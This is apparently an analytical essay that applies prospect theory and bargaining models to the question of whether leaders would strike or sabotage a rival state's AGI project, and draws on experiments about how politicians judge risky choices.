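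From any of the first three reference points, a strike looks like a way to reduce a loss, but it is most tempting when success would bring the leader exactly back to the reference point. A leader who wanted 200 and has 100 is disappointed even if the strike works. That far below his reference point, each further unit lost makes little difference to him, so the chance of success he needs before striking moves back towards the 60 per cent that expected value requires. Thwarted ambition alone is therefore a weak reason to gamble, but it becomes a strong one if he thinks a strike could win him the race. If success brought the full 200, expected value would require a 30 per cent chance, and he would accept about 14 per cent.

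If the leader's reference point is peace, he counts the strike itself as the loss, because an attack puts at risk things his country has now.

A leader may feel several of these at once. Higgins, Kanze and colleagues (2018), in *The Loss of Loss Aversion*, concluded from a review of research that people may use more than one reference point at a time, and that even the status quo is not always neutral. A president could see both a vanishing lead and a war as losses, and the standard theory has no rule for combining the two.

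Governments also decide in groups. Levy objected to the idea of a collective frame because reference points belong to individuals, and suggested that part of the bargaining inside a government may be over whose reference point the others adopt. An adviser who opposes a strike might describe the rival's AGI as an advantage the country never had, because people give up a possible gain more easily than a possession. If neither side prevails, the group may settle on a mixed frame that is less extreme than its members' own frames.

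### The leading and the trailing power

For the state that is ahead in AI, the possible reference points other than peace are mostly the same. The state has the lead, expects to keep it, and wants to keep it, so if the rival gets AGI first, the leading state loses by all of these measures.

Some evidence suggests that American officials press harder in such a position. *Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* examines 100 disputes that the United States opened under Section 301, the law that lets it retaliate against unfair foreign trade practices. American policymakers were more resolute when trying to avoid losses than when seeking new gains. However, the worst outcome of a trade dispute is a tariff war, so the finding supports the direction of the effect but is little guide to its size when the target has nuclear weapons.

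The trailing state is harder to classify, because whether it faces a loss, measured from the present, depends on whether its leaders believe that AGI brings domination. It now has second place, its independence and perhaps a nuclear deterrent. It would keep most of this if a rival's AGI only lengthened the rival's lead, but would lose most of it if that AGI made the deterrent useless.

The trailing state may already be in the loss frame if it measures its position against its aspirations. People stick with the status quo more often than expected-utility theory predicts, but Levy argued that they are drawn to their reference point rather than to the status quo itself. When the two differ, the same bias pushes people away from the status quo. A state that regards first place as its rightful position could therefore want to change the status quo for years before its rival has built anything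 dangerous.

A loss frame also does not determine which gamble a leader takes, since he could race recklessly instead of striking. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang worry that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival. Tolerating that risk is also risk seeking in losses, and it requires no attack. For a trailing state with a capable AI industry, racing may be more tempting than striking.

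### Gains become normal faster than losses

Levy describes experimental evidence that people adjust their reference points to gains almost immediately but to losses slowly. Jervis (1992) explored the political consequences of this pattern in *The Political Implications of Loss Aversion*. The quick adjustment to gains follows from the endowment effect, the tendency to value a thing more once one owns it. In experiments, people typically ask about twice as much to sell an object as they would pay to buy it, and the change begins as soon as they have the object. People therefore treat a gain as a possession at once and count its later removal as a loss.

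The slow adjustment to losses is less well explained. One reason may be that accepting a loss means giving up hope of reversing it, while a person who keeps the old reference point can go on treating the loss as reversible. Levy conceded that researchers knew little about how fast different people adjust, or under what conditions.

If leaders behave this way, a state that built AGI first would soon see its monopoly as normal and would run large risks to keep it. Burdette and Demelash thought a state was relatively more likely to start a preventive war to preserve an AGI monopoly than to prevent one. They reached that view without relying on psychology, but the endowment effect also suggests it. The overtaken state would still measure its losses from the old balance of power. Each side could then see itself as defending what was rightfully its own, and the threatened state's sense of loss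 would make it less likely to give way.

### A slow decline and a sudden one

In *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, Levy argued that the strength of the preventive motive depends partly on how fast a state expects to decline and how far behind it expects to end up. Prospect theory adds the question of whether the leader experiences the decline as one loss or as many.

Suppose the rival's progress takes the 40 units in four steps of 10, through better models, then faster research, then new weapons, then economic weight. A leader who looks only at the next step compares a certain loss of 10 with a strike that might lose him everything. By the formulas, he would need about a 93 per cent chance of success to strike at the first step. If he accepts each new position before the next step arrives, he would still need 89 per cent at the last. His state can therefore lose all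 40 units without a strike ever looking attractive to him.

Slow adjustment changes this, but only for some strikes. After three steps the state is down to 70. If a successful strike would restore it to 100, a leader who still measures from 100 would accept a 51 per cent chance of success, while one who had come to accept 70 would demand about 74 per cent. If a successful strike would only halt the slide at 70, the first leader would require about 92 per cent and the second about 89, so measuring from 100 gives the first leader no extra reason to attack. Sabotage that delays a rival's training run is closer to the second kind of strike, because it does not recover the ground already lost.

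A sudden shift puts the full 40 units into one loss, the case that most favours gambling, but the leader has to notice it in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary on MAIM, warns that a rapid breakthrough could happen before a rival had identified it and acted. It cites a small-scale precedent, DeepSeek-R1, a model that a Chinese company released in January 2025 after developing it at considerably less cost than comparable American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. If a rival's AGI arrived in the same way, the leader of the threatened state would learn of his loss too late for a strike to prevent it.

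The most dangerous pace is between these extremes, fast enough that a leader sees the rival's progress as a single large loss but slow enough to leave time for an attack. A leader could also count the loss in advance. If he is convinced that an intelligence explosion turns a small lead into an overwhelming one, he may treat the first sign of it as a loss of the whole 40 units, whatever the actual pace.

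### Would leaders see a certain loss coming?

The earlier calculations also showed that a leader's extra willingness to strike nearly disappears if he thinks the loss is 95 per cent likely instead of certain. So the prediction holds only if leaders are convinced that a rival's AGI will arrive soon and that they will lose their position as a result.

The timing of AGI is likely to be in doubt. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 experts that Rendall and colleagues cite, respondents gave even odds that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Estimates have shortened since then, and many researchers now expect AGI within a decade. Even so, a leader who faces an election in two years can find an expert to tell him that AGI won't arrive until a successor is in office.

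A leader can also find experts who doubt the consequences. Sceptics point out that even a brilliant design has to go through procurement and production before it changes an economy or an army, which would slow any shift in power. Fearon raises a different doubt, asking how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that nobody can yet conceive of. Rendall and colleagues reply that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk. Their reply is logically sound, but it concerns what leaders ought to believe, and people who struggle to picture a danger seldom feel sure that it is coming. Rendall and colleagues also observe that decades without a nuclear war have led governments to behave as if deterrence will never fail.

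On the other side, leaders can see growing evidence that AI could greatly speed up technological progress. AI coding agents are now crucial to AI engineering, which Rendall and colleagues regard as arguably an early stage of the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion. More than half the participants in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks. A leader who took that answer seriously would have less reason for hope.

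A leader can be alarmed by a loss short of extinction or conquest. As AI Frontiers notes, national security officials use "existential threat" to cover the loss of a country's powers and the disadvantages that follow. This broad usage makes it easier for a leader to believe he faces such a threat, but he may also call a loss existential when it is much smaller than the losses that make gambles attractive in prospect theory.

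Officials may also mistakenly become certain of a loss. The commentary gives a hypothetical example in which American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service. Under prospect theory, a false alarm that everyone believes has the same effect as a true one. An intelligence report that gives a range of possibilities does not have this effect, because the leader can still hope that the loss will never come.

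### What American and Chinese officials have said

The American government talks about AI as a race. Rendall and colleagues report that in September 2026 President Trump proclaimed "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and said the United States was "leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so". His administration titled its 2025 AI action plan *Winning the Race* and has declared "global AI dominance" its aim. In 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

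Most of these statements describe gains, since winning, acquiring and dominating all mean ending up with more than one has. Trump's second remark is different because he says the United States is ahead and expects it to stay ahead. If he means it, his reference point is an American lead, and a Chinese AGI would be a loss relative to that. But none of these statements describes a Chinese AGI as a certain loss that the United States would have to prevent by force.

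China's public statements fit less easily with the idea of a race to AGI. Its national strategy aims at global leadership in AI by 2030, and that aspiration could serve as a reference point. But Rendall and colleagues find that China does not obviously talk or act in public as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost the entire story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so this may be changing. A government that does not talk about a race is less likely to talk about losing one, though it could still privately fear losing.

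It is unclear how much any of this reveals about what leaders believe. Levy distinguished the frame a person holds from one he adopts to persuade others, and warned that people may occasionally choose a policy first and the frame afterwards. Talk of a race is useful to AI companies and to a government that wants fewer rules for them. The Trump administration has cited the risk of losing ground to competitors when arguing against regulation. Rendall and colleagues trace much of the lobbying for competitive policies to the technology industry and compare it with earlier cases in which groups with inside information exaggerated foreign threats.

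Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence. The United States has repeatedly loosened its export controls on powerful chips, and now allows Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. A government convinced that a Chinese AGI would end American independence would be very unlikely to let China buy the means to build one. Officials who defended the sales as a way to keep China dependent on American suppliers would still be reasoning like people managing a competitor, not people facing a certain catastrophe. The two countries also have not yet adopted the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race.

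These acts weigh against the idea that Washington is in a deep loss frame today. They are weaker evidence about a later crisis, when the rival's progress would be more visible. Rhetoric might also help create a belief that leaders do not yet hold. A president who has told voters for years that the country is winning has taught them to see losing the lead as a defeat, and his successor will have to answer to them. Role-played crises are a better way than speeches to study what officials would do once they took the danger seriously.

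### Loss aversion as a reason to hold back

Loss aversion can keep a leader at peace just as well as it can lead him to gamble on war, although writers who apply prospect theory to war usually focus on the gamble. People tend to count the costs of leaving the status quo as losses and the benefits as gains, and because losses weigh more, they stay where they are. A strike would mostly risk things that exist now, such as soldiers, cities, trade and the leader's own office, to protect things in a future he has to imagine.

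Suppose a strike is certain to work and would prevent 40 units of later losses from the rival's AGI, but would cause some immediate loss of lives and money. On expected value, the strike is acceptable if the immediate loss is below 40. A leader who already feels the rival's AGI as a loss of 40 would agree. But a leader who measures from today's peace would see the prevented losses as a future gain of 40 and weigh that gain against an immediate loss. Under Tversky and Kahneman's estimates, he would refuse any strike whose immediate loss exceeded about 16 units.

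Politics may strengthen the effect. Levy suggested that the public punishes leaders for failures more than it rewards them for successes, in which case even a leader who isn't loss averse would act as if he were. In *Loss Aversion in Politics*, Alesina and Passarelli (2015) showed in a model of majority voting that loss aversion among voters produces a bias towards the status quo. Voters might also punish a leader for letting a rival win the AI race, but they can see who died in a war and when, while a slow decline in relative power may not show until he has left office.

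Prospect theory's prediction that leaders facing losses will gamble is least reliable for a strike on a nuclear power's territory, which could bring catastrophic loss. Levy noted that risk seeking in losses may break down when the possible loss is that severe.

This argument for restraint is strongest before the leader has made any threat. Once he has publicly threatened to act if the rival crosses a certain limit, and the rival has crossed it, doing nothing also brings a loss, though perhaps a small one compared with a war. He stands to lose his reputation and perhaps his support at home, and Levy listed both among the things that leaders will take more risks to keep than to acquire.

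The restraint also depends on the kind of strike. Bombing a data centre puts lives and cities at risk within hours, so the losses are vivid and the leader is responsible for them. Covert sabotage threatens much less of what he has, and if it stays secret he may never have to answer for it. A leader strongly attached to the present peace could refuse to bomb and still approve an operation to corrupt a training run, because he does not see the sabotage as ending that peace.

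## How the threatened state's own losses affect the outcome

A government that halts its AI project under threat loses the money it has spent, its lead over other countries, and its standing as a state that does not take orders. Its leader may gamble to avoid those losses, just as the leader of the threatening state may gamble to avoid living under a rival's AGI. Below, the coercer is the state that threatens to strike, and the target is the state with the AI project.

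### Whether a demand to halt is deterrence or compellence

Strategists generally think compelling a state to stop something is harder than deterring it from starting. Schaub (2004), in *Deterrence, Compellence, and Prospect Theory*, points out that expected-utility theory gives no reason for this. Under that theory, if the target ends up in the same position, it should not care whether complying means giving something up or never acquiring it. Compellence would be harder only if some outside factor, such as the embarrassment of visibly giving way, regularly made it so.

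Jervis was among the first to apply loss aversion to politics, and Levy lists among its implications that deterring an adversary is easier than making it undo what it has done. Prospect theory explains the difference by the target's reference point, since a state compelled to reverse course loses something it already has, while a deterred state only forgoes a gain. The coercer usually thinks it is defending something too, so each side may take more risk than expected value justifies.

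Suppose the target's position is worth 100 units if the target continues its project and nobody strikes, 70 if it halts, and 40 if it continues and the coercer strikes. The table shows the results of applying Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formulas to these invented numbers.

| How the target judges halting | Chance of a strike above which it halts |
|---|---|
| By expected value | 50% |
| As a gain forgone (reference point 70) | 21% |
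| As a loss (reference point 100) | 64% |

Schaub's experimental findings similarly show that deterrence took less effort than expected and compellence took more. As the stakes and the threatened harm grew, the relative effort fell substantially for deterrence but only slightly for compellence. If that holds for governments, the gap would be especially wide for AGI, though no experiment can put a country's independence at stake.

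A demand to stop AI development can be deterrence, such as a warning not to begin a certain training run, or compellence, such as an order to shut down a project already under way. In prospect theory, though, the target's response depends on what it thinks it already has. A government that has spent years preparing for AGI may regard it as its own before it exists, and would then resist even a warning not to start. Levy also expects it to be harder to deter a state from recovering losses than from making gains. A country building AI to regain a rank it believes it has lost would therefore be hard to deter from the outset.

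Because people adjust to gains almost at once, the target may count a new capability as a possession as soon as it has it. A threat meant to deter the target from building the capability then becomes a threat meant to compel the target to give it up. In the example, the chance of a strike needed to secure compliance rises from 21 to 64 per cent. This is a reason to draw the line early, well short of anything the target has built, although the evidence that the project is dangerous is also weakest then.

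### From the threat to retaliation

When the coercer makes its threat, the target is the side that faces a certain loss. It can halt and lose 30 units, or continue and risk losing 60. How far prospect theory favours defiance depends on the size of the demand. If halting meant losing only 10 units, the target would comply once it thought a strike about 14 per cent likely, slightly below the 17 per cent threshold based on expected value. If halting meant losing 40, it would continue until a strike seemed about 83 per cent likely, compared with 67 per cent based on expected value.

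Making a threat public can move the target from one of these cases to another. Governments threaten in public partly because it makes backing down harder, and so makes the threat more believable. But the target also loses more standing if it gives way in public. If that raises its loss from 30 to 40 units, the threat works only if the target thinks it is at least 83 per cent likely to be carried out, up from 64 per cent. A private threat binds the coercer less but is easier for the target to obey.

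Once the target has defied the threat, the coercer faces a sure loss if its leader is convinced that the project will succeed. In the earlier example, a leader who would lose 40 units by waiting needed a 51 per cent chance that a strike would succeed. If he would lose another 10 units in reputation and support at home by backing down, he would need a chance of about 36 per cent. Under expected value, the threshold also falls, but by less, from 60 to 50 per cent.

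When both sides see themselves as facing losses, a threat can become more credible and still fail. Suppose the target first puts the chance of a strike at 40 per cent, then raises its estimate to 60 after learning that the coercer's leader sees AGI as a certain loss. A target that followed expected value would now halt, but one that sees halting as a loss would continue until its estimate exceeded 64 per cent. The threat has fallen slightly short, so the chance of an attack has risen from 40 to 60 per cent without the target complying. Raising the estimate above 64 per cent would work, but it takes much more resolve than expected value suggests.

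After a strike, the target's leader must choose between accepting the loss and retaliating. Levy expects leaders who have suffered losses to take excessive risks to recover them. That predicts retaliation only if retaliating could recover some of the loss. Firing missiles at the attacker does not rebuild a data centre, although it might prevent a second strike or restore the target's standing. The target may also gamble by rebuilding in secret, faster and with fewer safety checks. Anger and public pressure could produce retaliation even where it recovers nothing, but these motives are not part of prospect theory. Covert sabotage may prevent retaliation for a while, since a government that blames a software fault has nobody to retaliate against.

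If the target retaliates, the coercer suffers new losses. Its leader can accept them and stop, or hit back in the hope of a better outcome. Levy argues that because people adjust slowly to losses, they often let past losses influence decisions when they should not. Both governments may therefore keep judging outcomes against where they stood before the crisis and see each new round of fighting as a chance to get back there. As with the first strike, this prediction is less reliable the more likely nuclear war becomes.

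### Formal models of bargaining with loss frames

A step-by-step analysis leaves out the deal that both sides should normally prefer to war in Fearon's 1995 model. Suppose two states are dividing something worth 100 units. In a war, each has an even chance of winning all of it, and each loses 10 units whoever wins. Each therefore expects 40 units from fighting, so both prefer any division that gives the coercer between 40 and 60. War then requires a further cause, such as private information or the lack of a binding promise.

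In *Prospect Theory and Coercive Bargaining*, Butler (2007) added Tversky and Kahneman's value function and a probability-weighting function to Fearon's model. He compared four kinds of reference point: one based on power, an equal or fair share, versions of the status quo, and an extreme claim to everything. Each side's bargaining behaviour depended on both its own reference point and the other side's. He showed that bargaining could fail even when both sides knew everything relevant about each other. If that is right, better intelligence about a rival's intentions and capabilities would not always prevent an attack.

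Maresca (2025), in *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining*, derives the result for states that both claim everything. With the numbers above and the median student's parameters from 1992, his formula implies that the coercer would rather fight than accept less than about 55 units, while the target would rather fight than concede more than about 45, so no division satisfies both. He also proves that when both states claim everything, even a slight willingness to gamble on losses, or a slight distortion of probabilities, rules out a deal if the costs of war are low enough, a condition that low-cost sabotage fits better than bombing.

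In this version of the model, loss aversion alone cannot rule out a deal. It only narrows the range of acceptable divisions, and it does so because Maresca applies the loss-aversion multiplier to the share of the prize but not to the costs of war. That choice is hard to justify, since deaths in a war are losses too. If the multiplier of 2.25 also applies to the costs, it cancels out, and a narrow range of deals reappears, between about 49 and 51 units. With realistic parameters, then, whether bargaining fails can depend on whether the modeller applies the multiplier to the costs.

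The states' reference points affect the outcome more. If both states regard an equal division as normal, the same parameters in Maresca's full model give a bargaining range from about 36 to 64, wider than the 40 to 60 for states that follow expected value. Loss aversion helps keep the peace in this case because each state fears losing what it has more than it hopes to take the rest. Maresca concludes that preventing some conflicts may require changing what the parties feel entitled to, but he does not show how a government would do that.

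Carlson and Dacey study the state that issues the threat. In the traditional deterrence game, this state is the Challenger, which decides whether to threaten a Defender without knowing the Defender's preferences. In *Sequential Decision Analysis of the Traditional Deterrence Game*, Carlson and Dacey fixed the value of the status quo at zero to simplify the analysis. In *Sequential Analysis of Deterrence Games with a Declining Status Quo* (2006), they let it fall, which suits the case of a state watching its rival approach AGI. Political scientists commonly claim that a leader avoids risk while the status quo is acceptable and takes risks once it is not. Carlson and Dacey found that these claims hold only under certain conditions and are sometimes false. Whether a leader takes risks also depends on how the status quo compares with the other possible outcomes, such as winning or being forced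 to back down.

Carlson and Dacey (2008), in *The Sensitivity of Critical Risk Values to Small Changes*, report that a very small change in how the Challenger values the status quo can flip its decision to threaten. Nobody can measure a president's view of national decline that precisely, so the models support a general warning that loss frames can lead to a crisis but are little use for predicting a particular one.

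Unlike an ordinary prize, an AI project makes whoever keeps it stronger in the next dispute. Fearon (1996) studied such prizes, with strategic territory as the usual example, and concluded that a state should give way bit by bit, even until it is eliminated, as long as each concession shifts power only slightly. Movsisyan (2021), in *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining*, finds this hard to reconcile with how strongly states resist even minor territorial concessions. She proposes that a state expecting to lose accepts more risk and cares more about the distant future, and calls the result "reactive resolve". Her simulations with these assumptions differ substantially from the earlier results.

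Movsisyan's argument applies to the target of a demand to halt. A government that pauses its most advanced training runs this year will be weaker when the coercer demands something else next year, so it has reason to consider the whole series of likely concessions, not just the first. Caring about the future is not irrational, and Movsisyan presents her theory as compatible with rational choice. Resistance for this reason is therefore poor evidence that leaders distort values or probabilities.

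### Reassuring the coercer

Since much of the danger comes from what each side expects to lose, a government could try to reduce the other side's expected loss. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could do this if it were about to gain a decisive strategic advantage through AI and its adversaries might attack it. Restraint means that the United States would not use this advantage to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if it easily could. Patell and Guest claim only that this strategy deserves comparison with the alternatives, not that it is the best one.

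They identify two obstacles to trusting a promise from the United States. The first, the power-shift problem, is that evidence from today may reveal little about how a much stronger United States would act. A penalty that would deter it now might not do so once AI had made it far richer and other countries could no longer punish it. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change. A president who means to keep a promise may leave office, or may come to want domination once it is within reach.

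In their game-theoretic model, an adversary does not know whether the United States is restrained or aggressive, and must decide whether to attack before the United States gains the advantage. A promise not to dominate restrains an aggressive United States only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as the gain from domination. If domination would bring 100 units and the penalty were 30, the United States would still gain 70 by breaking its promise. Spending money up front as a sign of good faith does not help in this model, because an aggressive state would also pay to avoid an attack and then exploit its advantage.

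Patell and Guest therefore look for penalties that would still work after the shift in power. For example, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it has little control over and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, that country could seize or destroy the chips. Other proposals would make domination technically harder by building AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only in response to an attack. An adversary would have to verify that these limits worked and that no secret data centre held a system without them. Patell and Guest acknowledge that the necessary technology is immature and that the US government is very unlikely to accept the most far-reaching ideas today.

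Their case for trying reassurance anyway rests on the adversary's doubts. The adversary may be unsure whether AI can deliver a decisive advantage, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would use it to destroy other countries' independence. It may also expect to catch up later, in which case restraint has to last only until then. Reassurance therefore only has to keep the adversary's fear too weak to justify an attack.

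As an invented example, suppose an adversary puts the probability of each of the three doubtful points at 80 per cent, given the ones before. The chance of domination, q, is then about 51 per cent. If domination would mean a loss of 100 units and a strike has an even chance of averting it, striking reduces the expected loss by about 26 units. Striking is therefore worthwhile if the strike itself brings losses of 20 units. If reassurance lowers only the last estimate, from 80 to 50 per cent, q falls to 32 per cent and striking reduces the expected loss by only 16 units. The adversary should then hold back, even though it still thinks the United States is as likely as not to abuse its power.

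This argument depends on incentives and beliefs, so it holds even for a leader who strictly maximizes expected value. Prospect theory affects only how much a given amount of reassurance achieves. Decision weights change fastest near certainty and near zero, so some reassurance could have a large effect on a leader who has become certain of defeat, but much less on one who already seriously doubts that the state will lose. Removing the last small chance of domination would also matter a good deal, but that requires the kind of guarantee that Patell and Guest consider hardest to provide.

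### Making compliance less costly

The coercer can also reduce what the target loses by giving way. Schaub's *When Is Deterrence Necessary?* (2009) discusses an American military concept that combines threats with convincing the adversary that "restraint will result in an acceptable outcome", and notes that scholars have given little thought to the benefits of restraint. Levy's essay on the political scientist Alexander George also highlights offering inducements alongside threats. For an AI project, the coercer could pause its own work at the same time, share some of the benefits of AI, or ask for inspections instead of a halt. In the earlier example, reducing the target's loss from 30 units to 10 lowers the chance of a strike needed to make it comply from 64 to 14 per cent, and few coercers could raise the credibility of a threat by that much.

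Schaub also warns that a threat can provoke a state that had no intention of acting. If a government regards its AI programme as mainly commercial, a threat to bomb the programme might show that government that its rival considers the technology decisive.

*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends dropping the threat altogether. Its author, Michael Mazarr, suggests that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and disperse and protect their AI systems so that each could survive an attack. This would spare both governments the choice between submission and defiance. Mazarr concedes there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem. Under his plan, the United States would also keep investing so that it never falls decisively behind, and Chinese leaders might see that investment as the threat the promises are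 meant to remove.

The kind of loss an agreement imposes on each side may matter as much as its size. Levy expects states to cooperate more easily in distributing gains than in distributing losses, and more easily when cooperation means leaving something alone than when it means paying for something. If two countries promised not to train systems beyond a level that neither has reached, both would mostly give up future gains. If they promised to shut down systems already in use, they would lose things that their companies, armies and citizens rely on, and the country with more of these systems would feel that it was losing more.

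## Experiments on the public, politicians and officials

The thresholds in the earlier examples are based on the choices of 25 graduate students comparing sums of money. Psychologists and economists have since given thousands of people similar choices. A smaller set of experiments has tested elected politicians, senior officials and military officers, who are more like the people who would decide on a strike.

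### Students and the public

In 1979, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to choose between losing 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain (about a typical family's monthly income) and an 80 per cent chance of losing 4,000. The gamble loses 3,200 on average, which is worse than the certain loss, but 92 per cent chose to gamble. When the same sums were gains, 80 per cent took the certain 3,000. Most people also avoided the gamble when the loss was very unlikely. Of 72 people, 83 per cent preferred losing 5 pounds for certain to a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 5,000.

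In another pair of problems, two groups chose between the same final sums, 1,500 pounds for certain or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but from different starting points. One group imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between gaining 500 for certain and an even chance of gaining 1,000. The other imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000. In the first group, 84 per cent took the certain option, and in the second, 69 per cent gambled.

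Tversky and Kahneman's 1981 disease problem applies the same idea to lives. A disease threatens to kill 600 people. One programme will save 200 of them, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. With this wording, 72 per cent of participants chose the first programme. Other participants read that 400 people would die under the first programme and that the second had a two-thirds chance that all 600 would die, and 78 per cent of this group chose the second programme.

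Some of this effect may come from how people read the sentences. David Mandel argued in 2014 that many take "200 people will be saved" to mean at least 200, which makes the certain programme look better than it is. In his experiments the effect vanished when the text made clear the numbers were exact. But Joseph Simmons and Leif Nelson had found in 2013 that the effect remained when they added the word "exactly". The disease problem also produces an unusually large effect. In a 1998 meta-analysis of 136 papers on framing and risky choice, Anton Kühberger found that the average effect was small to moderate.

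The 1979 results have held up well. Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave the original problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, changing little except the currency. They found that 94 per cent of the items replicated, though the effects were often smaller and results varied between countries.

### The dispute over loss aversion

Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024) combined 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles. On average, a loss weighed 1.96 times as much as a gain of the same size, compared with the 2.25 that Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1992. With the newer figure, the leader in the earlier example who has already accepted the rival's AGI would need about an 84 per cent chance of success before striking, instead of 86.

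Critics question whether the loss aversion coefficient describes a stable trait. Lukasz Walasek and Neil Stewart showed in 2015 that changing the range of gains and losses participants saw could make loss aversion disappear or reverse. A loss of $10 seems worse to someone who has mostly seen smaller losses. On this view, the average of about 2 partly reflects which gambles experimenters choose to offer.

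*Cumulative Prospect Theory in the Laboratory* challenges the idea that people judge outcomes against a reference point. Experimenters rarely take people's own money, so they usually give participants a sum first and then offer gambles that could lose part of it. Each participant here made 100 choices between pairs of lotteries. The great majority added the two amounts together and judged the net payment, so describing part of it as a loss made little difference. A theory that distorts probabilities but has no reference point fitted their choices better than prospect theory did. If leaders were like these participants, a president would make the same decision whether outcomes were compared with today's balance of power or with a world with a foreign AGI. But it is easier to ignore the loss of money received ten minutes ago than the loss of a position a country has held for decades.

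Ryan Oprea argued in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* (2024) that much of the evidence for prospect theory reflects mistakes with complicated options rather than attitudes to risk. Participants in his experiment valued lotteries made up of 100 boxes of money, with one box chosen at random to determine the payment. They also valued "deterministic mirrors", which paid the average of all the boxes and so involved no risk. If ten boxes hold $25 and the rest are empty, for example, the mirror is worth exactly $2.50. Participants misvalued the mirrors in much the same way as the lotteries, appearing to overweight small probabilities and to be loss averse even though the payment was certain. People who made larger errors on the mirrors also tended to show stronger anomalies on the lotteries.

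Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues replied in 2025 that many participants had probably confused the two tasks. Three-quarters of participants had missed at least one question testing their understanding of the instructions. Among the rest, the prospect-theory pattern largely disappeared from the mirrors but remained in the lotteries. This weakens Oprea's claim considerably, although excluding three-quarters of the sample leaves an unusually careful group, and complexity may trouble careful people least.

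The two explanations lead to different advice for a leader deciding whether to strike. If complexity causes the errors, the leader might make large ones, because the choice is far more complicated than any lottery, but staff could correct them by laying out the expected losses plainly. If the choices reflect what people want when they face a loss, a clearer briefing would not change the leader's mind.

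### Legislators facing the same problems

Elected politicians might choose differently from students because they have more practice, or because ambitious people run for office and voters choose among them. *How politicians make decisions under risk* describes an early experiment in which politicians faced political choices with known probabilities. They violated expected-utility theory, but less than students did. They were less cautious than students about gains and less willing to gamble on losses.

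Linde and Vis (2017), in *Do Politicians Take Risks Like the Rest of Us?*, found that Dutch members of parliament departed from expected utility in the direction that prospect theory predicts, though somewhat less than other people do. The members faced standard gambles for real money and some invented political decisions. Vis and Stolwijk, in *In ‘A League of Their Own?’*, found that the members responded to losses and gains much like the comparison group of students, but distorted probabilities less.

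A leader who distorts probabilities less would not be safer in every case. In the earlier examples, distorting probabilities made a leader facing a certain loss more willing to strike, but it also made him more cautious about a small risk of catastrophe. A politician like the Dutch members would therefore be a little less willing to take an ordinary gamble, but also less afraid of an unlikely nuclear war.

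Linde and Vis also found that votes mattered more than policy in setting the members' reference point. A leader who judges his position by opinion polls might be in a loss frame because he expects to lose an election, whatever the state of the AI race. He might then gamble even without the distortions of values and probabilities that prospect theory describes. In 1994 George Downs and David Rocke described what they called gambling for resurrection, in which a leader about to lose office may prolong a war because victory could save his job and defeat would lose him only the job he was going to lose anyway.

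The best evidence on framing comes from *Nonrepresentative Representatives*, in which Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) tested serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They gave the disease problem to 154 members of parliament and 1,557 citizens. The table shows the estimated share who chose the gamble, from their *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*.

| Respondents | When the text counted lives saved | When the text counted deaths |
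|---|---|---|
| All members of parliament (154) | 41% | 80% |
| All citizens (1,557) | 36% | 71% |
| Belgian members (82) | 41% | 83% |
| Canadian members (43) | 34% | 79% |
| Israeli members (29) | 53% | 69% |

The wording shifted the politicians by 39 percentage points and the citizens by 35. The Israeli result is the weakest, and with only 29 members it could easily be due to chance. For the full sample, a rough calculation from the published intervals suggests that the true effect on politicians could be from 10 points smaller to 18 points larger than the effect on citizens.

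Each member saw only one version, so nobody knows which of them would have chosen differently under the other. If the loss wording made no one more cautious, about 41 per cent of the members would gamble under either wording, 20 per cent under neither, and the remaining 39 per cent only under the loss wording. A particular president could belong to any of these groups, so framing might not affect that president's choice at all, even if its average effect among politicians is strong.

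Sheffer and colleagues also told some members that they would have to answer for their choice. Overall, 54 per cent of those members gambled, compared with 60 per cent of the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Accountability appeared to make Belgian members more cautious and Canadian members less cautious, but neither result is firm. Levy expected the public to punish leaders more for failures than it rewards them for successes, but these answers give no clear sign that having to answer for a choice makes gambling less appealing.

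Framing effects also appear in local politicians. Sheffer and Loewen (2018), in *Accountability, Framing Effects, and Risk-Seeking by Elected Representatives*, gave 440 American local politicians a modified disease problem and found that the wording changed their stated choices. Vis and Stolwijk compared 211 elected local politicians in the Netherlands with 260 students and concluded that the politicians mostly judge and decide like other people.

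### Throwing good money after bad

A leader whose threat has failed has already spent money and prestige on it, so how he responds to sunk costs may matter as much as how he responds to a sure loss. Sheffer and colleagues tested responses to sunk costs with a $500 million government loan programme that had returned less than planned. Officials wanted another $100 million, which they projected would recover both the new money and the shortfall. Of 382 members of parliament, 84 per cent voted to continue the programme, compared with 71 per cent of 4,415 citizens.

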